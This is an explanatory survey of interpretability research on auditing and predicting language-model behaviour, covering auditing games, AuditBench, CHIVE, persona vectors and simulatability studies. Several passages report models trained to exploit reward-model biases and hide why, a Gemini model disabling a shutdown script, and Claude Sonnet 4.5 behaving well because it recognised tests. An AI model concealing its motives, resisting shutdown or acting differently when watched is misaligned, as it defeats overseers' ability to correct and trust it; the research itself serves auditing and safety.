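Researchers can measure how much these tools help by training a model to have a flaw and asking an auditor to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues introduced one such model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its training text included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models (programs that score a language model's replies during training). Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal the reason. For example, it puts chocolate in recipes because, according to the invented study, reward models give such recipes higher scores. To succeed, an auditor must discover that the model is exploiting known biases in reward models, rather than just notice a behaviour such as adding chocolate.

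Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an automated auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, look for the model's hidden motivation using various sets of tools. According to Anthropic, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time when it had natural language autoencoders but no access to the training data. Without the autoencoders, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to produce an odd recipe, read the autoencoders' descriptions of the model's internal states across the reply, and found references to "known reward model biases".

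This is a real advantage, but a single audit still fails more than 85% of the time. If audits were independent and each had a 13% chance of success, seven would give about a 62% chance of at least one correct report (1 − 0.87⁷). The developer would then have to work out which report was correct. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals. This change seems fair, since the old rules favoured auditors who found the training documents, but it probably raised the new tool's score.

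In the experiment, the autoencoders mainly helped the auditor connect odd behaviours it had already seen to a common cause, and did not significantly increase the number it found. Their usefulness also depended on the choice of layer. Descriptions taken just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while descriptions from two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular biases but not the idea behind them. Someone auditing an ordinary model wouldn't know in advance which layer to choose. When the auditor could search the early training text, which contained the fake documents, searching alone worked well and the autoencoders added nothing.

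Access to a model's internals looked less useful in a larger benchmark, *AuditBench*. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattery, inventing citations or secret loyalty to a country. They used two methods to implant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess. An automated investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

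The most successful tools were black-box ones. Text completion drops the chat format and has the model continue a piece of raw text. Persona sampling has it write the user's next message, and prefilling fixes the first words of its reply. Each worked much better when a helper model wrote many varied prompts for it:

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | 58.0% |
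| Persona sampling with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to promote honesty | 22.3% |

Without the helper, the three sampling tools did no better than ordinary chat. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any kind of model. On the easiest group of models, the five tools that used the models' internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. These gains did not carry over to harder groups, where tools that had worked on easy models often made the investigator perform worse.

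These numbers depend heavily on how the flaw was planted. The easier models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and text completion with a helper succeeded on them more than 80% of the time. It helped much less on models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all when those models had the stronger training against confessing. Real flaws are probably more often like the ones learned from conversations, since few developers train on documents that describe a model's faults. AuditBench did not test the natural language autoencoders because they appeared three months after it.

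Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator often failed to benefit from a tool that produced useful evidence. Sometimes the investigator barely used the tool. At other times it couldn't distinguish the useful evidence from the noise, or it had the right evidence but didn't form a hypothesis from it. A more capable investigator might therefore get more out of the same tools.

*Pando* (2026) identifies a further problem with such comparisons. If questioning a model is enough to reveal its behaviour, an internal tool can look useful even if it only prompted better questions. *Pando* therefore uses models that explain themselves truthfully, misleadingly or not at all, and gives every method the same record of questions and answers. When the explanations were truthful, questioning the model matched or beat every internal method. Internal access helped only where a method isolated the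 features that drove the decision, and most methods didn't. This suggests using internal tools mainly on models whose explanations are missing or unreliable, but it can be hard to tell from the outside which models those are.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Planted flaws in image classifiers were easier to find than natural ones, and the same may be true of language models. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviour that nobody had planted. The paper's system, CHIVE, runs a model 30 times on each of tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real users. An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the replies and flags anything unexpected. It then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to see what makes the behaviour more or less common.

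In one case, the open model Gemma-3-27B was explaining code that contained a function with parameters named "max" and "min". It said that calling the function with 10 and 2 would return a number from 2 to 9, but the code returns a number from 2 to 11. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 replies. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. The model was apparently relying on the names instead of following the arithmetic, so one can predict errors in any program with misleading parameter names.

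CHIVE found other causes that would be hard to guess. One model invented a file name because its instructions included the rule "NO other text", which prevented it from mentioning that the file was missing. Without that rule, it always mentioned the missing file. CHIVE doesn't use activations and costs about one or two dollars per investigation, so it is a strong black-box alternative to the internal tools.

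Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether tools for reading a model's internal states improve predictions of its behaviour. They gave another AI system a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. They counted an edit as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's frequency moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it moved by 15 or less. Some predictors saw only the transcript. Others could also query a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle (a model that answers questions about activations) up to five times.

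None of the three tools improved the predictions. The result was the same for two target models and for predictors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and it didn't change after Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better prompts and settings for the tools. This finding is especially persuasive because several of the researchers had helped to develop the tools. Three of them, Ong, Kantamneni and Marks, also co-wrote the natural language autoencoder paper.

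The tools seem to have failed because their output rarely connected the part of the prompt that the edit would change with the resulting behaviour, although it usually mentioned both. When an edit did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. The predictor had to guess the link from seeing the prompt detail and the behaviour mentioned together, and in many cases the transcript already gave the same hint.

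The CHIVE result is consistent with the Russian case, where the descriptions suggested an idea and people spent time testing it. The CHIVE test gave the predictor a ready-made hypothesis, which removed the step where these tools are supposed to be most useful, coming up with one. The predictor also couldn't run experiments, because they would have revealed the answer. Still, the result means that a description of an activation is a poor basis for predicting what will happen when the input changes.

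### How much of a large model can people understand?

Results like these have changed researchers' goals. In December 2025, Nanda's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to fully explain how neural networks work. Instead, it would choose practical tasks with measurable results and try the simplest methods first. The team had expected, for example, that sparse autoencoders would produce classifiers that coped better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

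In one of the team's examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer that would shut down after a certain step. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script even when the researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. They investigated by reading its written reasoning, without using its internal states. The reasoning suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they added that the shutdown took priority over the maths, it always allowed the shutdown.

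Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misconduct in a set of Anthropic's safety tests, apparently because it was good at recognising tests. Researchers at Anthropic calculated the difference in activations between prompts that described a test and prompts that described real use, and subtracted it from the model's activations as it ran. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple subtraction.

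Some readers thought the team was giving up too much. One commenter argued that the most important discoveries rarely come from people who plan their work around its likely impact, and gave Newton and Darwin as examples. The team accepts that part of the field should keep doing curiosity-driven research, but thinks too many researchers already prefer it.

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team has moved from trying to understand networks fully over the long term to work that should improve safety within about 18 months. The team now concentrates on monitoring misconduct that models don't mention and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, though it still does some basic science. One reason for the change is that reading a model's written reasoning, which worked for the shutdown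 problem, may be getting less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems than its predecessors without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Black-box methods have done better than internal tools in most comparisons so far, so the case for internal tools rests partly on black-box methods getting worse.

Others think the field abandoned its original goal too soon. In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that networks are much easier to understand than most researchers believe. The usual view is that a network has more concepts than neurons, so it stores unrelated concepts in the same neuron, and researchers need something like a sparse autoencoder to separate them. A famous example was a neuron in an early image model that responded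 to both cats and cars, but Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape found in both.

Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to neurons gradually extending their role. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself". He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

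The essay drew both praise and criticism. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, from the Alignment Research Center, said that people understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside leading models. His figure may conflict less with Cammarata's 90% than it seems to, because researchers can name what most neurons respond to without knowing how thousands of them combine to produce an answer.

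The number of neurons involved is also a practical obstacle. In a companion paper from Goodfire, researchers kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the active parts of one model's layers, and its prediction loss rose by just 2.9%. The blog post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed if their loss was allowed to rise by the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about 20 times as many as the smallest, and someone would have to take all of them into account to explain a single token.

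The blog post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises Goodfire's work but points out that nobody knows whether its techniques apply to commercial models with unpublished designs. The post also recalls that researchers originally wanted to reverse-engineer language models to anticipate problems before they appeared in use, including in situations unlike the training data. A label based on the text that usually activates a neuron may not describe what the neuron does in those situations.

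## Predicting behaviour on unseen inputs from a model's internals

Researchers can test whether an explanation still holds in unfamiliar situations. They record a model's internals on familiar data, use them to predict what the model will do on unfamiliar data, and then run it on that data to check the prediction. The cleanest version of this test uses a model that could have learned either of two rules that give the same answer on every familiar input.

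### Two rules for the same brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers (the type of network behind language models) to label strings of brackets as true or false. Suppose o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n. Two rules fit the training data:

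- Equal count: o(n) = c(n).
- Nesting: o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j.

In "(())", the running difference o(j) − c(j) is 1, 2, 1, 0, so the string satisfies both rules. In "())(", it is 1, 0, −1, 0. This string satisfies the equal-count rule because the counts are equal at the end, but it breaks the nesting rule because the third bracket has no earlier opening bracket to match. Li and colleagues kept all strings on which the two rules disagree out of the training data, and used 1,000 of them to find out which rule each model had learned.

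Every model labelled at least 99% of familiar strings correctly, but the models disagreed widely on the unfamiliar ones. Sixty-six models labelled all of them true, as the equal-count rule requires, and 28 labelled at least 90% of them false, as the nesting rule requires. Another 18 labelled a string true whenever it began with an opening bracket. This shortcut gets half of the false familiar strings wrong, so the models can't have relied on it there, and a test on familiar strings would have missed it. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings.

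The forecast came from the models' attention heads. Each head gives every bracket a weight, which determines how much information the head takes from that position. The models answer at a marker after the last bracket, so the researchers looked at the weights each head assigned from that marker. In the familiar false string "()))", the running difference is 1, 0, −1, −2, so the last two brackets violate the nesting condition. A head tracks violations if it gives both of these brackets more weight than either of the others, or gives both less. Li and colleagues called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both violating and non-violating brackets.

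They predicted that any model with a hierarchical head would follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head did. But 32% of the models that followed the rule had no hierarchical head, so the absence of one is much weaker evidence of how a model will behave than its presence.

The researchers also tested forecasts on models they had held back. These are the AUC scores, where 0.5 is guessing:

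| Basis for the forecast | Training settings seen before | New training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Simple attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings were the number of layers, the number of heads per layer and the strength of weight decay. Someone who already knows how similar models behave can therefore make a better forecast without examining the model's internals. The internals help when the settings are new, though 0.73 is far from reliable. Simple statistics, such as how much weight falls on the last tenth of the string, did slightly better than the heads, so the forecast didn't require understanding what the heads were tracking. The 0.85 is also somewhat inflated, because the test included one-layer models, which never learned nesting and never had hierarchical heads.

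### Heads that predict a rule and suppress it

Li and colleagues tested whether the heads predict the nesting rule because they carry it out. They forced every head to spread its attention evenly, which removes the pattern but leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

The result depended on the type of head. A violation-detecting head always gives more weight to violating brackets. A sign-matching head does so only if the string's last bracket is a violation, and otherwise gives more weight to non-violating brackets. When the researchers evened out the attention, models with violation-detecting heads followed the nesting rule less often, as expected, but models with sign-matching heads followed it *more* often. Although sign-matching heads were more common in models that followed the nesting rule, they made those models follow it less often.

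Li and colleagues suggest that the heads may be a side effect of learning the nesting rule, or may do something useful on familiar strings and malfunction on unfamiliar ones. Either way, they could be a good sign of the rule without causing it. The researchers compare this to genetics, where studies have linked red hair to how people respond to painkillers. An anaesthetist could use that link without believing that the hair itself changes the drug's effect. An explanation can therefore predict behaviour well even if it isn't faithful.

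The reversal appears when the researchers classify heads by what they do on *unfamiliar* strings, but the forecast used heads classified on familiar strings. An appendix to the paper reports that evening out the attention of those heads tended to weaken the nesting rule, whichever type the head was. A quarter of the sign-matching heads switch to favouring violations on unfamiliar strings, which may account for the difference. The experiment therefore shows that a head can predict the model's behaviour without causing it, but not that the heads used in the forecast usually oppose the rule.

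The same intervention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were weakly correlated (0.24). Removing a component and rerunning the usual tests may therefore show little effect even if the model depends on that component for edge cases.

A second experiment used 79 models that turn English statements into questions. A model can turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into a question by moving "does" to the front, but this fits two rules, because "does" is both the first auxiliary verb and the main clause's auxiliary. The rules give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where moving the first auxiliary produces nonsense. Li and colleagues predicted that a model would follow the main-clause rule if it had an attention head that focused on the main clause's auxiliary in familiar sentences.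 Of the models with such a head, 76% followed the rule, and 85% of the models that followed the rule had such a head. These figures imply that predicting the main-clause rule for every model would have been right about 67% of the time. Removing the heads' attention patterns made almost no difference to the models' behaviour.

### Checking whether a model is using its usual method

A forecast about a model's general rule doesn't identify which of its answers will be wrong. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict these errors, mostly in the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one task, the model must complete a sentence such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a drink to". The answer is Anna, and earlier research suggests that models find it partly by determining whether it is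 the first or second name.

The researchers' best method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model is still doing this on a new prompt:

1. Use familiar prompts that the model answers correctly to find the part of its activations that holds the position ("first" or "second"). Copying the right part from one prompt into another should change which name the model gives.
2. Run the model on the new prompt. Record its answer and the same part of its activations.
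3. Copy that part into several familiar prompts. If the model answered the new prompt with the first name, it should now answer each familiar prompt with the first name there.
4. Calculate the share of familiar prompts that produce the expected answer. A low share predicts that the answer to the new prompt is wrong.

Another task asks whether an item's price falls between two others. Huang and colleagues changed the currency format, for example by replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign, which should make no difference to the answer. They compared counterfactual simulation with the model's own confidence and with probes, which are small classifiers that read something from activations (here, whether the answer will be correct). The AUC scores were as follows:

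| Predictor of wrong answers | Familiar format | Changed format |
|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Probe on activations with no causal role | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Probe on activations with a causal role | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The probe on causal activations was the best predictor until the currency changed, so identifying the causal activations was not enough for robust prediction. Most of the robustness came from testing what those activations did in other prompts. Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of ten altered tasks, with an average AUC about 14% higher than that of earlier methods. It was less useful on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to algebra. These questions have little in common except the need to pick an option, so the researchers knew only a small part of how the model answers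 them.

Huang and colleagues found that causal features predict errors better than non-causal ones. I think this is compatible with the bracket experiment, because the two studies made different comparisons. Li and colleagues compared many models, and a harmless side effect can be informative if it tends to develop alongside a particular rule. Huang and colleagues compared inputs to a single model, where the question is whether the process that usually produces correct answers is still running.

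Counterfactual simulation works only if someone has already identified the mechanism. It also requires running the model on the unfamiliar input, so a person still has to think of an input such as the peacock first.

### What a feature attribution cannot settle

People also use feature attributions to predict what a model would do if an input changed. The two toy horse classifiers had identical attributions but treated a tagged car differently, so the attributions could not have predicted that difference. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general.

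Income can receive the same attribution in two loan models that respond differently to a raise. Suppose an applicant earns £40,000, and integrated gradients compares this with a baseline income of zero. Model A's approval score rises by 0.1 for every £10,000 of income, so the applicant scores 0.4. Model B's score rises by 0.2 for every £10,000 up to £30,000 and then falls at the same rate, so the applicant also scores 0.4. Integrated gradients attributes 0.4 to income in both cases, because that is the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's score of zero. But a raise to £50,000 would increase the applicant's score to 0.5 under model A and reduce it to 0.2 under model B.

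The theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model simply adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear. The theorem also needs two assumptions:

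- The feature can vary continuously around the input, and the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. For a question about incomes from £35,000 to £45,000, a baseline of zero is enough.
- The class of possible models is rich. For any behaviour within that range, the class must include models that behave that way there and are made of simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

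Suppose a user wants to tell two behaviours apart, such as a score that rises with income and one that falls, using only the attribution. Let specificity be the guaranteed probability of correctly recognising the first behaviour, and sensitivity the guaranteed probability of correctly recognising the second. Then, however the user interprets the attribution,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin flip scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no interpretation is guaranteed to do better than guessing. The proof changes the model outside the range in question, which can give the attribution any value without affecting the behaviour the user cares about. There is therefore always a rising model and a falling model with the same attribution.

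This is a worst-case result, so it may not hold for real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tried to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether small changes to the feature would affect the output much. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in nearly every case. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input, such as the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data but not on images. The image tests treated each pixel as a separate feature, which seems harsh because most testers want to know about something larger, such as a copyright tag.

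The theorem leaves several options open. Attributions work for linear models, and the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. A user can also just query the model repeatedly. Suppose the output can't change faster than L times the change in the input. If a feature changes by up to δ and an effect of at least ε would matter, n random queries will detect such an effect with probability

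1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and will never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a 92% chance of detection. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features, though, and ten pixels that can change together need roughly 20,000 queries for a chance of over 90%.

The theorem applies only to people who rely on the attribution alone, not to testers who also edit the input and rerun the model. It also doesn't cover attention patterns or activations, which can contain information that an attribution leaves out.

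### Forecasting what training will change

Further training can also make a model's behaviour unfamiliar. For example, fine-tuning a language model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated messages such as "I am bored". Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and it would be useful to predict it before training starts.

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are one possible basis for such a forecast. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the method needs only a description of a trait in words, such as "flattery". It takes the model's average activation when the trait is present and subtracts the average when it is absent:

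persona vector = average with the trait − average without it

Subtracting this vector from the model's activations suppresses the trait, and measuring how far the activations lie along it shows how strongly the trait is present. The measurement suggests a way to screen training data. If the replies in a dataset lie further in the flattery direction than the model's own replies, training on them will probably make the model flatter people more.

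That reasoning depends on the direction keeping its meaning as the model changes. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) offers some support for this because directions taken from early versions of the language model OLMo-3-7B still influenced the same traits in the finished model. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a more cautious use of trait directions. At each checkpoint during fine-tuning, the developers run 115 neutral prompts and measure how far the model has moved along each direction. This can warn them during training, but it isn't a forecast from the data.

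Activations recorded before fine-tuning partly predict how a model will behave afterwards. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of 32-billion-parameter models on hundreds of questions, then fine-tuned the models on harmful data such as risky financial advice. A statistical model based on the earlier activations explained 20% to 50% of the variation in how well aligned the later answers were. However, it learned from some of the fine-tuned model's alignment scores before predicting the rest, so it could forecast which questions would get poorly aligned answers, but not whether a new dataset would cause misalignment at all.

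Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of such forecasts in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They took 24 traits, such as cooperation and power-seeking, and fine-tuned three models on 50 examples of one trait at a time. After each run, they measured how much the other 23 traits had shifted. Some side effects were unwelcome. In all three models, training for cooperation increased compliance with harmful requests, and training a model to claim sentience increased its tendency towards self-preservation.

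Hunter and colleagues then compared ways of forecasting these shifts. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a forecast put all the shifts in the right order, and 0 that it was no use:

| Basis for the forecast | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same training on the other models | 0.71 |
| Instructing the model to show the trait, without training | 0.58 |
| The average shift after training on other traits | 0.58 |
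| Predictions by Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.35 |
| The shift after training on neutral examples | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's predictions about itself | 0.24 |

The best of these forecasts comes from trying the training on another model, and none of them uses activations. Much of the shift also had little to do with the trait, since the average shift from training on *other* traits predicted it fairly well. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so some of the unexplained variation may be due to chance. In a separate analysis of an earlier model, they found that the geometry of its activations only partly matched its behaviour.

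### Three standards for an explanation

Some of these methods forecast well without identifying a cause, and others identify a cause on familiar data that stops mattering elsewhere. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that explanations could become a way of evaluating models, but only if they meet three standards:

- Falsifiable: some test could prove the explanation wrong.
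- Reproducible: the method finds the same mechanism each time, and the explanation survives changes to the data.
- Predictive: the explanation states what should happen under conditions that nobody has tried.

They illustrate the need for prediction with a hypothetical translation model whose training data includes only male doctors and no other men. It translates "the doctor" into Spanish with the masculine "el", and a particular neuron is active whenever it does so. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would suggest a bias, or to men, which would not. Both explanations fit the training data, just as both bracket rules did. Only the second predicts that the neuron will be active for a man who isn't a doctor, so a sentence about such a man would distinguish them, as "())(" does for the bracket rules.

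Lee and colleagues then judge four families of methods. Two are familiar from language models, sparse autoencoders and attention patterns. Probes are the third. The fourth is concept bottleneck models, which first detect concepts that experts have chosen, such as signs of arthritis in a knee X-ray, and base their answer on those. These are the verdicts:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
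|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention patterns | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family of methods meets all three standards. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility because the features they find depend on their training data. In one case, a feature for refusing requests that was found in chat conversations did not carry over to ordinary web text. Concept bottleneck models do better on falsifiability because an expert can correct a concept and see whether the model's answer changes, but the concepts rarely transfer to another task.

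The table records the researchers' judgements rather than measurements, and some look debatable. Attention patterns did predict behaviour in the bracket experiment, though only in small models built for it. The "yes" for probes seems too favourable, given that changing the currency format lowered a probe's AUC from 0.96 to 0.69. It may make more sense to judge specific claims about specific models than whole families of methods. For example, the prediction that "@@" would disrupt line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku was falsifiable, and a test confirmed it.

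### From toy models to large ones

In the bracket experiment, Li and colleagues had advantages that developers of large models lack. They knew both candidate rules in advance, had a test that distinguished them, and could train hundreds of similar models to see which internal patterns went with which rule. They expect individual attention heads to matter less in larger models, and interpretable structure to be harder to find.

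Finding features in a large model is no longer the main obstacle. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Their team had previously used the method on a one-layer model. They found features for things as varied as the Golden Gate Bridge and errors in code, and could change the model's behaviour by adjusting them. But they had no rigorous way to check whether the features faithfully captured the model's computations, and the method's success on a large model doesn't show that forecasts based on it will also carry over.

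Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that most studies of internal mechanisms examine a single model, often at a single point in its training. When researchers find a mechanism in GPT-2 Small, they usually don't know whether GPT-2 Medium has it, or whether it would appear if they retrained the small model from a different random start. Tigges and colleagues did compare model sizes and stages of training, and found that mechanisms were consistent at a high level, which is encouraging.

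The random seed used in training can greatly affect how well a model generalises. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small models on facts about cities, such as the distances between them, varying only the seed. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines joining cities. Each fine-tuning example used cities that were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test examples mixed the two groups. Test accuracy ranged from 7% to 50% across the models.

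A probe of each model's activations before fine-tuning partly predicted this. The tenth of models with the best probe scores included 7 of the 15 that later did best, where a random tenth would include one or two, but about three-quarters of the models in that tenth were not among the best. Yang and Park also showed that the internal representation was a cause of better generalisation, because training a poor model to copy a good model's activations made it generalise better. They repeated this with Pythia-160M, a real though small language model, and raised its accuracy on an unfamiliar task from about 26% to 40%. Their evidence from language models therefore covers only transferring a good representation, which is easier than recognising one in advance.

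Developers can already use smaller models to forecast a large model's average loss on ordinary text fairly well. But average loss is a weak guide to how a model handles edge cases. Yang and Park's models finished their initial training with losses within 5% of each other, and the 10% of models with the lowest losses included only two of the 15 that did best on the unfamiliar combinations of cities.

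## Whether explanations help people predict a model

Specialists with full access to a model made the forecasts from attention heads and activations. A doctor or regulator is more likely to receive a finished explanation and have to predict from it what the system will do next. Simulatability is how well people can do this. Measuring it is the most direct test of whether explanations help people predict a model's behaviour, but it is easy to measure badly.

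### Measuring the gain

There are two main kinds of test. In forward simulation, a person studies some of a model's decisions and then predicts its output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees one input and the model's output for it, and then predicts the output after the input changes. For example, the person might learn that a bank's model rejected an applicant who earns £30,000, and then predict its answer for the same applicant on £35,000. In both tests, the measure of an explanation's value is

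gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

The second term matters because people can often predict a model without understanding it. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a reader knows all the right answers. If the reader ignores the model and always predicts the right answer, they will be correct about the model 900 times but miss all 100 of its mistakes. If an explanation then raises the reader's accuracy by just two percentage points, to 92%, the reader must have predicted at least 20 of the mistakes.

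Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, allow for this by dividing the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

In the example, this is 0.02 / 0.10, or 20%. Another solution is to choose the test questions so that the model is wrong on half of them. A reader who always predicts that the model will give the right answer then scores only 50%.

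The explanation must also not reveal the output that people are asked to predict. LIME, for instance, displays the model's predicted probability, so anyone who sees a LIME explanation of a test input already knows the output. Researchers therefore need to explain some inputs and test people on others.

### Students and two small classifiers

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the first human-subject tests to combine these precautions. In these tests, 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics predicted the outputs of two kinds of classifier. One kind labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000.

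In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and made predictions for the same new inputs again. The counterfactual test also had two rounds, with explanations only in the second.

The researchers compared LIME with four other methods. Anchor gives a rule that is usually enough to produce the same output, such as the presence of a particular word. Prototype shows a similar known example. Decision Boundary edits the input step by step until the output changes, and Composite combines all four. These are the gains in percentage points, with the same 2,166 responses divided first by type of data and then by type of test:

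| Method | Reviews | Census data | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | **11.3** | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | **9.5** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| Composite | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

Only the two gains in bold were statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one such result in 20 comparisons. The margins of error were 8 to 13 points either way, so the study could easily have missed a useful effect. Still, it gives little reason to assume that an untested explanation helps.

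In one example, the model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. It switched to negative when "bittersweet" became "teary", "rich" became "vibrant" and "human" became "devoid". Anchor had explained the positive rating by the word "bittersweet". A reader can use that explanation to predict the likely rating when the word is present, but not when it has been replaced. After seeing explanations, students got only 7 of 13 predictions right on this item.

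Students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. A company that asks its users whether an explanation was helpful may therefore learn very little about whether it helped them predict the model.

### An apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms

A person can predict a model's output without noticing that the output is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested both abilities in four online experiments, in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a model. The first experiment, with 1,250 participants, varied whether the model used eight features or only floor area and the number of bathrooms. It also varied whether participants could see how much each feature added to the price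 or saw only the model's estimate. The apartments and estimates were almost identical for everyone, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

On ten ordinary apartments, people who could see the workings of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its estimates, while those who could see the workings of the eight-feature model did worse than people who saw no workings. Seeing the two-feature model's workings did not make people follow its estimates more closely, although on ordinary apartments they would have done better by copying the estimates than by adjusting them.

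The last two apartments were unusual. One was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it valued this apartment at $700,000 more than one of the same size with one bathroom. People who could see this in the model's workings corrected its estimate less than people who couldn't. The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who could see the model's workings also made larger errors in estimating its sale price than people who couldn't, and people who had no model did better than people who had one.

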